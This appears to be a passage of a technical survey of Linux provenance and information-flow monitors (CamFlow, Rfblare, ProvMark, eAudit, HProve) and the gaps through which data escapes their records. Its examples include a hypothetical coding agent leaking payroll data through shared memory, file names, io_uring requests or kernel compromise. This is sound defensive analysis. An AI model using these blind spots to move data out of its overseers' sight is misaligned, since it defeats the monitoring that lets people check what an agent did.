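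Compilation is a reasonable test of everyday work because it involves many files and short-lived processes. But it doesn't measure Rfblare's overhead when large groups of processes share memory, which is when the closure becomes large and each new tag has to reach every member. Georget and colleagues also chose unique tags so they could check which source files had contributed to each output. They published the timings but not how many tags were missing or unnecessary, so the test provides little evidence about precision in practice.

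### Covert channels outside the model

The proof covers the copying of data between containers, but processes can also communicate through side effects. KBlare, on which Rfblare builds, ignores such covert channels. Georget and colleagues don't list the channels they exclude, but they describe one that Laminar closes. A process that tries to read an empty pipe normally has to wait, so it can infer something about what another process has done from whether it waits. Laminar prevents this by never letting reads from a pipe wait. Rfblare lets them wait because existing programs depend on it.

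Timing and the state of the processor's cache are also outside the model, as they were for LPM. Rfblare's list of monitored flows also omits semaphores, file names and file permissions, although a process could encode a message in any of them. For example, the script could read payroll.txt and create an empty file whose name contains a salary. The helper could then learn the salary by listing the directory, and no monitored flow would connect the two processes. In May 2017, Georget and colleagues described covering more covert channels as work in progress.

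A proof can cover some of these channels if the system also restricts what programs may do. Krohn and Tromer studied Flume, another information-flow system for Linux. They argued that a similar system, Asbestos, is inherently open to certain covert channels that can carry large amounts of data, and they proved that Flume doesn't have them. Their proof established noninterference, which means that a process cannot affect anything observable by another process that is barred from its information. Rfblare's tracking algorithm only records flows. Even a complete record of the flows it monitors could not show that the helper received no information about payroll.txt. It could show only that none of the file's text reached the helper through the listed channels.

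## CamFlow: shared memory in the graph and tests of what is recorded

Rfblare can show that payroll.txt may have contributed to report.txt, but not which processes and files the text passed through. CamFlow (2017) keeps a full provenance graph and adds edges for shared memory while programs run. A search can follow those edges like any others, whereas someone reading Hi-Fi's log has to work out which processes were sharing memory at the time.

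Pasquier and colleagues built CamFlow for cloud providers, who would run it in the operating system and stream the results to their customers' own analysis programs. After their trouble with PASS and LPM, they wanted a monitor that was easy to port to new kernels. CamFlow changed nine existing kernel files, compared with 87 for PASS and 74 for LPM.

### Hooks for objects and packets

CamFlow uses two kinds of LSM hook. One runs when the kernel allocates an object such as an inode or a socket, and lets CamFlow attach a small block of data that holds the object's identity and version. The other runs when a program accesses the object, and CamFlow uses it to write edges. The kernel calls its security modules in a fixed order, with CamFlow last, so CamFlow doesn't record flows that another module has blocked.

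LSM has a hook for each incoming network packet, but Pasquier and colleagues found no equivalent for outgoing ones, so they used NetFilter, Linux's framework for inspecting and filtering packets. CamFlow identifies a packet by fields that normally stay the same in transit, including the addresses, the ports and the TCP sequence number. The sending and receiving machines can work out the same identifier, so CamFlow, unlike Hi-Fi, adds nothing to the packet that an attacker could strip. If a router rewrites the addresses, an analyst may have to match packets by content or timing instead.

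### A new node for each state

Suppose the script reads notes.txt and then writes to it. The script and the file now depend on each other. If each has only one node, the graph contains a loop, and a search can't determine which contents came first.

CamFlow avoids loops by giving each object a series of nodes, one for each state. In the 2017 design, any incoming flow creates a new version of the object that receives it. If the script reads notes.txt, writes report.txt and then reads payroll.txt, the graph contains these edges:

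- notes.txt → script, version 1
- script, version 1 → report.txt, version 1
- payroll.txt → script, version 2

An edge also joins version 1 of the script to version 2. A backward search from report.txt reaches version 1 but not payroll.txt, so it gives the right answer without comparing times.

In 2018, Pasquier and colleagues described a rule that creates fewer versions. An object gets a new version only if it receives information after it has sent some. If the script reads both files before it writes anything, one version is enough, because whatever it writes next could depend on either file.

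CamFlow's documentation calls this rule "node compression". A separate setting, edge compression, leaves out consecutive edges of the same type, so three reads of one file become a single edge. The graph still records the dependency, but not the number and times of the reads. The documentation warns that this may be undesirable in a security audit, yet its sample configuration turns on both kinds of compression.

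### The rule for shared memory

Earlier recorders logged the moment when a process attached to shared memory. According to Pasquier and colleagues, searches then either ignored the shared memory or became much more complicated. CamFlow instead adds edges whenever a process that shares memory exchanges information with anything else:

- When the process receives information, CamFlow adds an edge from the process to the shared memory.
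- When the process sends information, CamFlow adds an edge from the shared memory to the process.

This amounts to assuming that a process immediately copies everything it receives into shared memory and reads shared memory just before it sends anything. In the earlier example, the helper maps shared.dat at time 1 and the script maps it at time 2. The table compares the resulting edges.

| Time | System call | Edges if the recorder logs only the mappings | Edges in CamFlow |
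|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The script reads payroll.txt | payroll.txt → script | payroll.txt → script; script → shared.dat |
| 4 | The helper writes report.txt | helper → report.txt | shared.dat → helper; helper → report.txt |

CamFlow's four edges form a path from payroll.txt to report.txt. In the other record, a search finds that path only if it treats the mappings as still open, as it must with Hi-Fi's log.

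As with Hi-Fi and Rfblare, the path appears whether or not the script copied anything. Pasquier and colleagues call shared memory a major source of false positives and suggest tracking information inside applications to reduce them.

By 2018, CamFlow also applied the rule to threads. Each thread has its own node, and the threads of a process share its memory as state. The graph can therefore show which thread read payroll.txt and which one sent data to the network, but not whether that data came from payroll.txt, since both threads could use the same memory.

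### Writes that no later system call reveals

Suppose the script reads payroll.txt, copies the text into shared.dat and never makes another system call. The rule covers this write because CamFlow added the edge from the script to shared.dat when the script read payroll.txt, before the copying began.

The rule is less complete for receiving data than for sending it. If the helper reads the text from shared.dat but never sends anything, CamFlow adds no edge from shared.dat to the helper. This doesn't affect any file's history, because the helper hasn't written to one. But an investigator who asks whether the helper could have seen payroll.txt would find no path. Rfblare would have given the helper payroll.txt's tag at time 3.

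A similar problem arises if the script reads payroll.txt before it maps shared.dat. There may be no later incoming flow to trigger the rule, so the path depends on whether CamFlow treats the mapping itself as a flow from the script to shared.dat. CamFlow has a hook that runs when the file is mapped.

A chain of three processes exposes a more serious gap. Suppose the script shares one.dat with the helper, and the helper shares two.dat with an uploader. Every mapping is already in place when these events happen:

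1. The script reads payroll.txt, and CamFlow adds payroll.txt → script → one.dat.
2. The helper copies the text from one.dat to two.dat, using ordinary memory instructions.
3. The uploader sends the text to the network, and CamFlow adds two.dat → uploader → network.

The helper makes no system call at step 2, so the rule as Pasquier and colleagues state it adds no edge into or out of the helper. A backward search from the network packet reaches two.dat but not payroll.txt. Other activity by the helper could happen to add the missing edges, but only if, between steps 1 and 3, the helper sent something, which adds one.dat → helper, and then received something, which adds helper → two.dat. Rfblare finds this flow in every case, because its proved method for continuous flows joins chains of open flows.

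CamFlow also writes its edges before the kernel moves the data, so the pipe attack on KBlare might work on it. Unless CamFlow updates the edge when the read finishes, the graph would link the receiver to the version of the pipe from before the sender's write, and the receiver's output would have no path back to the source file.

### CamQuery's stronger claim

CamQuery (2018) extends CamFlow with queries that run inside the kernel as new edges appear. Like LPM's file-transfer tool, a query can stop confidential data from leaving the machine, so it too depends on the graph having no missing edges.

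Pasquier and colleagues aimed to record every flow between kernel objects and claimed stronger guarantees than earlier whole-system monitors could give. They based the claim on Georget and colleagues' static analysis and on CamFlow's kernel patch, which adds the missing hooks. They also analysed the code that runs at the hooks, which LPM's inheritance argument had not covered.

Their tool analyzes the source code and models each hook that CamFlow supports as a small graph of the nodes and edges the hook can produce. It then finds the hooks that each system call uses and generates a model of the whole call. Pasquier and colleagues check both sets of models by hand, which they say requires considerable knowledge of the Linux kernel. Their build system regenerates the models as the code changes.

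| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every flow meets a hook | Static analysis of Linux 4.3, and a patch for the gaps it found | CamQuery ran on Linux 4.14.15, which could contain new paths |
| Each call produces the right nodes and edges | Models generated from the source code | A running system may not produce everything in the model |
| The models are correct | Review by experts | A reviewer may overlook a missing edge |
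| Edges appear in the right order | None; Pasquier and colleagues assumed it and planned to formalise it | Searches and queries could miss a path |

The models are better evidence about what CamFlow records than about what it misses. If a call moves data in a way that CamFlow doesn't capture, the model has no edge for it, and a reviewer has to know that one belongs there to notice the omission. Pasquier and colleagues present the models as evidence of accuracy and base their completeness claim on the hooks. They refer readers to Bates and colleagues' analysis of LPM for the monitor's other security properties.

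Pasquier and colleagues also assume that nobody restores the machine from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. Suppose a coding agent reads payroll.txt and someone then restores a checkpoint from before the read. The restored system has no record of the read, but anything the agent sent to another machine remains on that machine. They regard this as a problem for all provenance systems.

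### Settings that remove parts of the graph

The completeness claim applies when CamFlow records the whole system. Users can instead record only selected files, programs or network addresses, but Pasquier and colleagues say the record is then no longer guaranteed to be complete. Users need every flow to a file to establish where its contents came from, and every flow from it to establish where they went. CamFlow can automatically follow information outward from a chosen file, which helps in finding leaks but may leave gaps in the file's own history.

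What CamFlow records depends heavily on these settings. The sample configuration in its documentation has whole-system capture turned off. Recording from boot and keeping provenance state across restarts are separate options, both also off by default.

The sample also marks the program file for bash, a common Linux shell, as "opaque", the setting CamFlow uses to exclude its own recording service. Coding agents often run commands through a shell, so an investigator would need to check this line before relying on the graph.

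The sample policy in the 2017 paper filters out two edge types, sh_read and sh_write, which appear to be the shared-memory edges. The current documentation includes the same filters but leaves them inactive. With the filters on, CamFlow would discard the edges that connect the script to the helper in the shared.dat example.

### How ProvMark isolates one system call

CamQuery's models describe what CamFlow could record for a system call. In *ProvMark*, Chan, Pasquier and colleagues (2019) tested what CamFlow and two other recorders actually recorded. They noted that the models over-approximate CamFlow's output and that nobody had yet automatically compared the models with CamFlow's run-time behaviour.

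A program that makes only one interesting call still produces a large graph, because Linux has to start the program, load its libraries and end it. ProvMark separates the call from this background in four steps:

1. The tester writes a short C program and marks the target call. ProvMark compiles it once with the call and once without it.
2. ProvMark runs both versions several times under the same recorder.
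3. For each version, it looks for two runs whose graphs have the same shape. It keeps the properties that match and discards those that differ, such as timestamps.
4. It finds the graph of the version without the call inside the graph of the version with it, and subtracts it.

The subtraction leaves the record of the target call. In the test of `close`, for example, both versions open `test.txt` but only one closes it. If the subtraction leaves nothing, ProvMark reports the result as empty.

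Finding one graph inside another can take exponential time in the worst case, but these graphs are small, and the full set of tests takes a few hours. A developer can save the results and rerun the tests after each change to the recorder.

### Results for SPADE, OPUS and CamFlow

Chan and colleagues tested three provenance recorders on 44 system calls from 22 families. SPADE built its graph from Linux's audit system, and CamFlow used its kernel hooks. OPUS intercepted calls to the C library, through which most programs reach the kernel. The table marks a graph as correct if the recorder's developers judged it correct, and several of those developers co-wrote the paper.

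| Result | SPADE | OPUS | CamFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct graph | 30 | 31 | 32 |
| Empty because of the recorder's design or settings | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Empty because of a limitation in ProvMark | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The totals are close, but every call counts equally toward them. By default, OPUS doesn't record reads or writes, so its graph can't show that notes.txt contributed to report.txt. SPADE and CamFlow record both.

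The nine calls that CamFlow does not record are not equally important. Three, the dup family, give an open file another descriptor number. This moves no data, and CamFlow's hooks still identify the file itself when the process later reads it. Two others create pipes, but CamFlow can still record the reads and writes that pass through them.

The other four create symbolic links and special files. A symbolic link stores the name of another file as text. Because the text can be anything, the script could use it to pass a salary to the helper, much as it could use a file name. If CamFlow doesn't record what created the link, a search can't trace the salary to the script.

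The result for tee, a call that copies data from one pipe to another, supports CamQuery's claim. Georget and colleagues had found no hook in this call. Of the three recorders, only CamFlow produced a graph for it, probably because of its patched kernel.

### Calls that leave no useful trace

A recorder can observe a call and still lose the connection that an investigator needs. This happened when SPADE recorded vfork, which starts a new process. Linux suspends the parent process until the child exits or runs another program, and the audit system reports a call only when it finishes. SPADE therefore received the child's actions before the call that had created it, and its graph contained the child but no edge from the parent. Chan and colleagues noted the fault, but the result still counts among SPADE's 30 correct graphs.

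A recorder can also miss a call that changes nothing. In its default configuration, SPADE detects some changes of user or group by comparing a process's old and new identity. The setresgid test set the group to its existing value, so SPADE recorded nothing.

Chan and colleagues describe another case, a failed call in which an ordinary user tries to replace the system's password file by renaming another file over it. OPUS recorded the attempt with its error code. SPADE recorded nothing, because its default audit rules cover only successful calls. CamFlow can in principle record some failed calls, but it didn't record this one.

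ProvMark also revealed ordinary software faults. One SPADE filter was supposed to merge repeated reads and writes but had no effect, because the filter and the recorder used different names for the same property. An analysis of hook placement could not have found this fault, because it was in later processing.

### What ProvMark left untested

None of the 44 calls maps files, attaches shared memory, uses sockets or sends through message queues, so the tests didn't cover CamFlow's shared-memory rule. The programs exercised each call's usual behaviour, but different arguments can send the same call along different paths through the kernel. Houssel and colleagues count 407 system calls in Linux 6.14, so the tests covered roughly a tenth of the interface.

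ProvMark handles only programs that behave the same way on every run. With concurrent processes, the graph may depend on which process runs first, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly. ProvMark therefore cannot test races like the pipe attack.

Even for simple programs, Chan and colleagues sometimes found small differences between CamFlow's graphs of repeated runs that they couldn't explain. They ran more trials and used the smallest pair of graphs that agreed. This gives a stable picture of what CamFlow usually records, but it discards the runs that would show how often an edge goes missing.

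### CamFlow and its tests in 2025 and 2026

CamFlow was easier to maintain than its predecessors, but its development appears to have stopped. Houssel and colleagues classed it as unmaintained in August 2026. The newest CamFlow kernel package on Cloudsmith's *Package Search Help* page appears to be Linux 6.0.5 for Fedora 36, built in October 2022, whereas Fedora 43 had reached Linux 7.0.12 by June 2026. CamFlow's website still describes the project as actively maintained, though without the resources for extensive testing.

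Houssel and colleagues ran CamFlow on Fedora 35 and measured how much it recorded under load. For each workload, they chose a type of event whose count they knew, such as the creation of 50,000 processes, and counted how many of those events were recorded. CamFlow recorded all the process creations, but it missed about 95% of the expected events in the network workload and 96% in the file workload. It also increased processor time by 55% and 45% in those two workloads, respectively. In 2017, Pasquier and colleagues measured an 11% increase in running time on a similar file benchmark, with different hardware and settings.

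These losses are consistent with ProvMark's result that CamFlow records file creation correctly, because ProvMark tested one call in a quiet program, while the 2026 benchmark wrote 50,000 files. The count doesn't distinguish entries that CamFlow lost from any that it merged or filtered out because of its settings. In either case, an investigator couldn't conclude from that record that a file was never written.

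Other researchers have worked on the limits of ProvMark's method. Chan, Cheney and Bhatotia extended it to programs whose runs can differ in *Provenance expressiveness benchmarking on non-deterministic executions*. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) addresses how a tester decides what a record should contain. It points out that a graph can satisfy the standard rules for valid provenance and still lack required entries. Its method first specifies separately which records each branch or triggering event in an execution must produce, then checks whether they are there.

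A tester could apply the same idea to CamFlow's shared-memory rule. Because the program would be written for the test, the tester would know that the helper had copied payroll.txt's text from one.dat to two.dat, even though no system call showed the copying. The specification would require a path from payroll.txt to the uploader, and the test would fail if CamFlow's graph didn't contain one.

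## io_uring, direct device access and a compromised kernel

ProvMark tested CamFlow with programs that use ordinary system calls, but not every program works that way. The term "kernel bypass" loosely covers three different situations. In the first, a program submits requests without the usual system calls, but the kernel still opens the files and copies the data, so a monitor at the LSM hooks still observes most requests. In the second, the kernel sets up access to a device and the program then exchanges data with the device directly, so the monitor observes only the set-up and the end of that access. In the third, an attacker takes over the kernel itself, and the monitor can no longer guarantee anything about later events.

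### Requests through shared queues

io_uring, which arrived in Linux 5.1 in 2019, lets a program place its requests in memory that it shares with the kernel. Suppose the script uses it to read notes.txt:

1. The script calls io_uring_setup. The kernel creates a submission queue and a completion queue, known as rings, and the script maps them into its own memory.
2. The script writes a request to open notes.txt into the submission queue, followed later by a request to read it.
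3. The kernel takes each request from the queue and carries it out.
4. The kernel writes the result into the completion queue, where the script finds it.

The script can call io_uring_enter to tell the kernel that requests are waiting. It can also ask for a polling thread, a kernel thread that keeps checking the submission queue. While that thread is awake, the script needs no further system calls to submit requests.

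A recorder tied to system calls logs the creation of the rings and perhaps some calls to io_uring_enter, but not the opens and reads submitted through the rings. Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, describes the same problem for seccomp, Linux's filter for system calls. Most of the data worth checking is in the submission queue, so container tools that depended on seccomp could only block io_uring altogether. A recorder could try to read the queue, but it would be subject to the same race that affects file names in ordinary calls.

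The LSM hooks are deeper in the kernel, where the two routes meet. A queued open request reaches the same file-open hook as an open call, reads and writes reach the file-permission hook, and sends and receives reach the socket hooks. Axboe (2021), in *[RFC PATCH 2/9] audit,io_uring,io-wq*, who maintains io_uring, made a similar argument when developers debated whether it needed its own audit records. He called the polling thread "just the delivery mechanism" and said the effect is the same as with an ordinary system call. Another developer, whom Axboe quoted, thought that any operation that skipped its system call's security checks "should just be fixed".

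These are developers' accounts of how the code should behave. The static analysis by Georget and colleagues can't confirm them because it covered Linux 4.3, which predates io_uring. io_uring also inherits any missing hooks in the code it shares with ordinary system calls. For example, it has its own version of tee, the pipe-copying call that had no hook in Linux 4.3. If the underlying function still has no hook, the monitor also misses tee requests queued through io_uring.

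### Who made the request, and when it finished

io_uring makes it harder to tell which process asked for something. Moore (2021), in *[PATCH v4 6/8] lsm,io_uring*, explains that processes can share a ring, as they can share any open file. A process can also register credentials with the ring, and any process that has access to the ring can then submit requests under them.

Suppose the script creates a ring with a polling thread and shares it with the helper. The helper submits a request to open payroll.txt. The polling thread carries it out with the ring's credentials, which came from the script. The hook runs, but a monitor that identifies actors by their credentials, as Hi-Fi does, would record the flow and attribute it to the script instead of the helper that requested it.

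The rings are also shared memory. Two processes that map the same ring can pass information through it directly, so a monitor needs to apply its shared-memory rule to the rings.

io_uring also creates a timing problem for a method like Rfblare's, which closes most flows just before a system call returns. A queued request can still be waiting for data after io_uring_enter returns, so a monitor that closed the flow at that point could miss data that arrived later. A polling thread makes no system call that could mark the end of the flow. The monitor would have to open the flow when the kernel starts the request and close it when the kernel posts the result.

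### Audit records and hooks since 2021

Linux's audit system had a larger gap than the LSM hooks did. It builds each entry from an audit context, a block of data attached to a running task, but it had prepared these contexts only for system calls. Moore (2021), in *[GIT PULL] SELinux patches for v5.16*, submitted the changes that extended them to io_uring, along with new LSM hooks. In the debate over an early version, quoted in a message from Metzmacher, one developer warned that leaving io_uring out of the audit log would create "a very serious blind spot". Metzmacher asked why the kernel's existing auditing wasn't enough.

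Briggs (2021), in *[RFC PATCH 2/9] audit,io_uring,io-wq*, tentatively suggested that the audit log could miss details of transfers made with a polling thread, and asked Axboe for corrections. When a program transfers data with ordinary calls, it makes a call for every buffer, and the audit system can log each one. With a polling thread, the log might show that the program had set up the transfer but not how often it repeated or whether it succeeded.

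The patch that adds the audit records, Moore (2021), in *[PATCH] audit,io_uring,io-wq*, gives io_uring's kernel threads an audit context and defines a new record type. Moore's sample record contains the operation's number (19, which closes a file), its result, and the process and user IDs, but no file name. The audit system puts details such as pathnames in accompanying records.

The patch also marks operations that the audit system should skip:

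| Audit entry | Operations |
|---|---|
| Yes | Opening and closing files; accepting and making connections; sendmsg and recvmsg |
| No | Reading and writing files; send and recv; splice and tee |

A program can therefore send the same data with or without an audit entry, depending on which send operation it uses. Since each exemption is a single line of code, an investigator should check the list of exemptions in the kernel that was running.

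The choice makes sense for the audit system's main users, because a log of opened files shows who accessed them. Grubb (2021), in *audit, io_uring, io-wq*, explained that these users work under regulations concerned with access to resources, and that logging every read and write "would flood the analysis". Grubb gave the example of a new medical discovery, where an organisation needs to know everyone who looked at the documents in case they leak.

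A record that a process opened notes.txt doesn't show whether the process read it. Since the audit system records both the opening and the closing, an analyst could assume that text may flow for as long as the file is open. This restores the missing edge but also adds some false ones. A process that receives an already open file from another process has no opening entry of its own, so the analyst also has to know which processes shared the file.

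LSM's coverage of io_uring has grown in several steps.

| Linux version or date | Addition | What a provenance monitor gains |
|---|---|---|
| 5.16 | Hooks for changing credentials and for creating a polling thread | The identity that a request used, and warning that later requests may need no system call |
| August 2022 | Hook for device commands | Notice that a program sent a command to a device |
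| 6.15 | Hook for permission to use io_uring | Notice that a process asked for a ring |
| 7.0 | Filters for individual operations | No entries, but some operations become impossible |

The hook in Linux 6.15 came with a way for SELinux to stop a program from using io_uring (Moore (2025), in *[GIT PULL] lsm/lsm-pr-20250323*). An administrator could already disable io_uring with a system setting.

Leemhuis notes that Linux 7.0 includes Axboe's filters. These run after the kernel has copied a request's data into its own memory, so the program can't change that copy after the filter checks it. A filter can allow or deny an operation but doesn't record it. According to the Linux manual page *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*, a filter on a task also applies to its child processes and can't be removed, but it doesn't affect rings the task created earlier.

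A filter that blocks io_uring can still help an investigator who has only a log of system calls. If an administrator applied the filter to a coding agent before it started, the agent's reads had to go through calls that the log could cover. The investigator would need to show that the filter was in place before the agent started and that the agent had no access to a ring created before it.

### Commands that only a device understands

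The 2022 hook covers an operation called uring_cmd, which carries a command to a device driver or another part of the kernel. The general io_uring code passes the command on without interpreting it. Chamberlain (2022), in *[PATCH 1/3] lsm, io_uring*, added the hook so that security modules could inspect these commands and at least refuse them.

Schaufler (2022), in *[PATCH] lsm, io_uring*, objected to an earlier version of the patch because every security module would need to interpret the commands of any subsystem that used the feature, or make "a wild guess about what to do". A provenance monitor has the same difficulty. It can record that the script sent command 7 to a disk, but unless it can interpret that disk's commands, it can't determine whether data moved to the script, from it, or not at all. The safe assumption is that data moved both ways.

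The security modules also use different hooks. Choi (2026), in *[apparmor] AppArmor io_uring*, pointed out in March that AppArmor, Ubuntu's usual module, used the two hooks from Linux 5.16 but not the one for device commands, whereas SELinux used all three. Vargas (2026), in *Landlock*, reported a similar gap in a module for sandboxing programs. These are gaps in access control. The kernel calls the hook whether or not AppArmor has a function for it, so a provenance monitor can attach its own function.

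Choi names NVMe passthrough, which lets a program address a solid-state drive below the level of files, as one use of these commands. The kernel still delivers each command, so the monitor can record each one, but without a file name.

### When the kernel leaves the data path

With remote direct memory access (RDMA), the network adapter copies data between a program's memory and another machine without involving the kernel in each transfer. The program first opens the adapter and registers a region of its memory. The kernel fixes that region in place and gives the adapter its location. After the two machines connect, the program puts requests in a queue that the adapter reads directly. If the registration allows it, the other machine can also read or write the region without any action by the program or its kernel.

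A monitor can record only the preparations for an RDMA transfer. LSM has hooks for InfiniBand, a type of network that supports RDMA, but they check things such as which network partition a program may join. A program registers memory by sending a command to the adapter's device file. To record the registration usefully, the monitor needs code that understands RDMA commands, which is the same problem Schaufler described.

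User-space drivers give a program control of a whole network card or disk. VFIO, Linux's framework for such drivers, lets the program map the device's registers and choose which parts of the program's memory the device may access. The program can then send packets without passing through the socket hooks and change disk blocks without passing through the file hooks.

VFIO normally depends on an IOMMU, hardware that restricts a device to the memory assigned to it. Without that restriction, whoever controls the device could make it overwrite kernel memory, including the monitor's code.

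Persistent memory is storage that the processor can address like ordinary memory. A suitable file system can map a file on it directly into a process, so a write changes the stored file itself and the kernel has no copy to save later. Much as with an ordinary mapped file, the monitor's hook runs when the process maps the file, but no hook runs when the process later reads or writes through the mapping.

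In all three cases, the monitor can treat the set-up as a continuous flow, one that stays open without further system calls:

| Technique | Set-up to record | Flow to assume | End of the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDMA | The process registers memory and connects to another machine | Process ↔ other machine | The connection closes |
| User-space driver | The process takes control of the device | Process ↔ device | The process releases the device |
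| Persistent memory | The process maps a file | File → process if read-only; otherwise both ways | The process removes the mapping |

This restores coverage but makes the record much less precise. Suppose the helper opens an RDMA connection, reads 200 files and sends the contents of one. The record has to link the other machine to all 200, and to anything the helper read before connecting. Everything the helper writes after connecting might also contain data from the other machine.

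Registering only a small region doesn't narrow this down, because the helper can copy any of its data into that region with ordinary instructions, which the kernel does not observe.

Disks cause the worst loss of precision. A program can take control of a disk only after the kernel's own driver gives it up, but someone may later mount a file system from that disk. The monitor has no record of which files the program changed, as with the writes to block devices that Hi-Fi could not match to files. If the disk holds 100,000 files, all of them may depend on the program.

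The rule also makes each set-up entry far more important. A monitor that misses one ordinary read loses the data from that read, but one that misses the start of an RDMA connection loses every transfer until the connection closes. The same happens if a process passes its access to another and the monitor does not extend the flow to the recipient.

### After an attacker takes over the kernel

Every guarantee discussed so far depends on the kernel calling the hooks and leaving the monitor's code and memory alone. An attacker who controls the kernel can skip a hook, change its entry or write an entry for something that never happened. Correct hook placement and a Coq proof don't help then, because the machine is no longer running the code that the researchers analysed. Measured boot doesn't help either if the attacker takes over after boot.

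What survives depends on when each entry was made and when it left the machine.

| Entry | What an investigator can rely on |
|---|---|
| Made and sent to a protected server before the takeover | The entry remains as the monitor wrote it |
| Made before the takeover but still on the machine | The attacker may have changed or deleted it |
| Made after the takeover | It may be false, and others may be missing |

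Records of the events that led to the takeover can therefore survive it. If a process loads a malicious kernel module, the monitor can record this before any of the module's code runs, but the entry reaches the server only if the monitor sends it before the attacker interferes. An attack through a flaw in the kernel may leave less evidence, since the decisive step could look like an ordinary system call.

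The investigator also has to work out when the takeover happened, but can't determine this from the machine's own entries, because a compromised kernel can keep sending plausible entries with arbitrary timestamps. If the server timestamps each entry on arrival, the attacker can't insert new entries into the earlier record, but the server can't tell whether a newly arrived entry is true. A claim such as "the agent never read payroll.txt" holds only for the period before the takeover, and only if every entry from that period reached the server.

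### Recording from the hypervisor

A monitor can avoid depending on the kernel it watches by running underneath it, in the hypervisor, which is the software that runs virtual machines. The kernel inside a virtual machine cannot directly access the hypervisor's memory. *HProve* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2019) describes a provenance recorder built at the hypervisor level to investigate malware that runs inside the kernel.

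They first tested their malware samples against Linux's audit system and found that malware could keep its own module out of the log. They didn't test Hi-Fi or LPM but concluded that the malware could bypass both, because both "intercept system calls". Both systems use LSM hooks instead, but the conclusion is still right because malware with full control of the kernel can interfere with those hooks too.

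HProve doesn't try to write a provenance graph while the machine is running. It records enough to run the same execution again:

1. The recorder saves the inputs that the virtual machine could not have computed for itself. These are data from input ports, hardware interrupts, and data that devices write directly to memory.
2. A replayer feeds the inputs back at the same points, so the virtual processor executes the same instructions again.
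3. During the replay, HProve notes which area of memory the kernel gives to each module it loads.
4. It also notes every write to the system-call table, the list of functions that handle system calls, and the address of the instruction responsible.
5. If that address is inside a module's memory, HProve attributes the change to that module.

In one test, an instruction at address f867445f changed the table's entry for open. HProve attributed the instruction to a module called Kbeast, whose memory began at f8673000. The published size of that memory, 215 bytes, appears to be a mistake, because the instruction is 5,215 bytes past the start. But Wang and colleagues compared HProve's results with the malware's source code, and the changed entries matched.

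Unlike any monitor at the hooks, replay repeats every instruction, including those that copy text through shared memory. In principle, an investigator could replay the script and the helper to find out whether text from payroll.txt passed through shared.dat. Wang and colleagues didn't build such an analysis. HProve follows changes to the system-call table, so its provenance graph covers far less than its recording does.

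HProve identified the changes made by ten of the twelve malware samples. It missed the changes made by the other two because they altered kernel structures it did not monitor. The recording probably contained evidence of these changes, but the analysis had no rule for finding it. HProve also needs information about how the kernel loads modules and calls functions, since the hypervisor handles instructions and memory, not files and processes.

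Replay is also slow. Recording all the modules together took 11 minutes and produced 148 MB. The two replays took 62 and 113 minutes, together about sixteen times as long as the recording. At that rate, one day of an agent's work would produce roughly 19 GB and take more than two weeks to analyse. An investigator could replay only a suspicious period, but would need the machine's state at the start of that period.

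HProve replaces the monitored kernel with the hypervisor in the trusted computing base. Wang and colleagues say that hypervisors generally have less code and deserve more trust, but their prototype is weak support for that. It used the QEMU emulator on an Ubuntu desktop, so it trusted both QEMU and the desktop's own Linux kernel, which together contain a lot of code. HProve's real benefit is that malware inside the virtual machine has to break out before it can alter the recording. Wang and colleagues left attacks on the hypervisor out of scope.

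### Covert channels

Covert channels such as file names, response times and the processor's cache state remain even when the kernel is trustworthy and every data path has a hook. Completeness claims usually exclude them by defining an information flow as the copying of content from one container to another. If the script reads a salary from payroll.txt and signals it to the helper by varying its use of the processor, no content is copied between containers, so the record still counts as complete under that definition.

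Designers could extend the definition to cover some covert channels. Creating a file, making a symbolic link and changing a semaphore are distinct kernel operations, so a monitor can record each one as an edge. LPM's list already includes semaphores. Recording these operations would add more entries and more false dependencies, because almost every program creates files and lists directories.

Timing and cache channels have no separate operation for a monitor to record, because every instruction takes time and almost every memory access can change the cache. A monitor could only assume that these channels were always open between every pair of processes. On a machine with 200 processes, that is 200 × 199 = 39,800 directed flows at every moment. The record would be complete, but every process would appear to depend on every other, so it could never rule out a dependency.

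Reducing a channel's speed is more practical than recording it, but helps less when the secret is small. At ten bits per second, a gigabyte would take about 25 years to send, while a 256-bit encryption key would take about 26 seconds. An investigator who knew the limit could argue that a large database hadn't left by that route, but couldn't rule out the loss of a password.

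## eAudit and records lost after capture

Even if a monitor's code runs for every flow and the kernel is not compromised, the log can be incomplete because records can be lost between the kernel and storage. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024) measured how many records existing Linux recorders lose this way. They then built a recorder, also called eAudit, that lost none in their tests.

### From the system call to the disk

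eAudit attaches small eBPF programs, called probes, to fixed points at the start and end of 80 system calls. Suppose the script reads payroll.txt on a machine that runs eAudit:

1. When the read call ends, a probe writes a record into a message cache, a small buffer that belongs to one processor core.
2. Once the cache holds about 100 records, the probe copies them as a batch into the ring buffer, 16 megabytes of kernel memory that all the cores share.
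3. After every eight batches, the kernel wakes eLog, an ordinary program that reads the ring buffer.
4. eLog writes the records to a file, which the kernel later saves to disk.

The script has the text before step 1 ends, so it keeps the text even if the record is lost. If the ring buffer is full at step 2, the new batch of records is lost. If an attacker stops eLog, records still in the kernel's buffers never reach the file. A crash can also destroy records that eLog has written but the kernel has not yet saved.

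Buffers differ in which records they lose. *WOOTdroid* (2026), which describes a recorder for Android, explains that tools based on Linux's ftrace tracer silently overwrite the oldest entries when the reader falls behind. An eBPF ring buffer keeps the old records and drops new ones. Hi-Fi's relay could do either, depending on its mode. In a long burst of activity, overwriting would erase the beginning of an attack, while an eBPF ring buffer would lose parts of what followed.

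### When a buffer starts to lose records

Let B be the number of records that fit in the buffer, λ the number arriving each second and μ the number that the reader removes each second. If λ is greater than μ, an empty buffer fills after

t = B / (λ − μ) seconds.

Suppose a program produces 500,000 records per second for ten seconds, the reader removes 300,000 per second, and each record takes 160 bytes. A 16-megabyte buffer holds 100,000 records and gains 200,000 per second, so it fills after half a second. From then on, 40% of new records are lost. The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

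| Change | Records that fit | Loss begins | Lost, out of 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.5 seconds | 1.9 million |
| Buffer twice as large | 200,000 | 1 second | 1.8 million |
| Records of 16 bytes | 1,000,000 | 5 seconds | 1 million |
| Reader removes 500,000 per second | 100,000 | Never | None |

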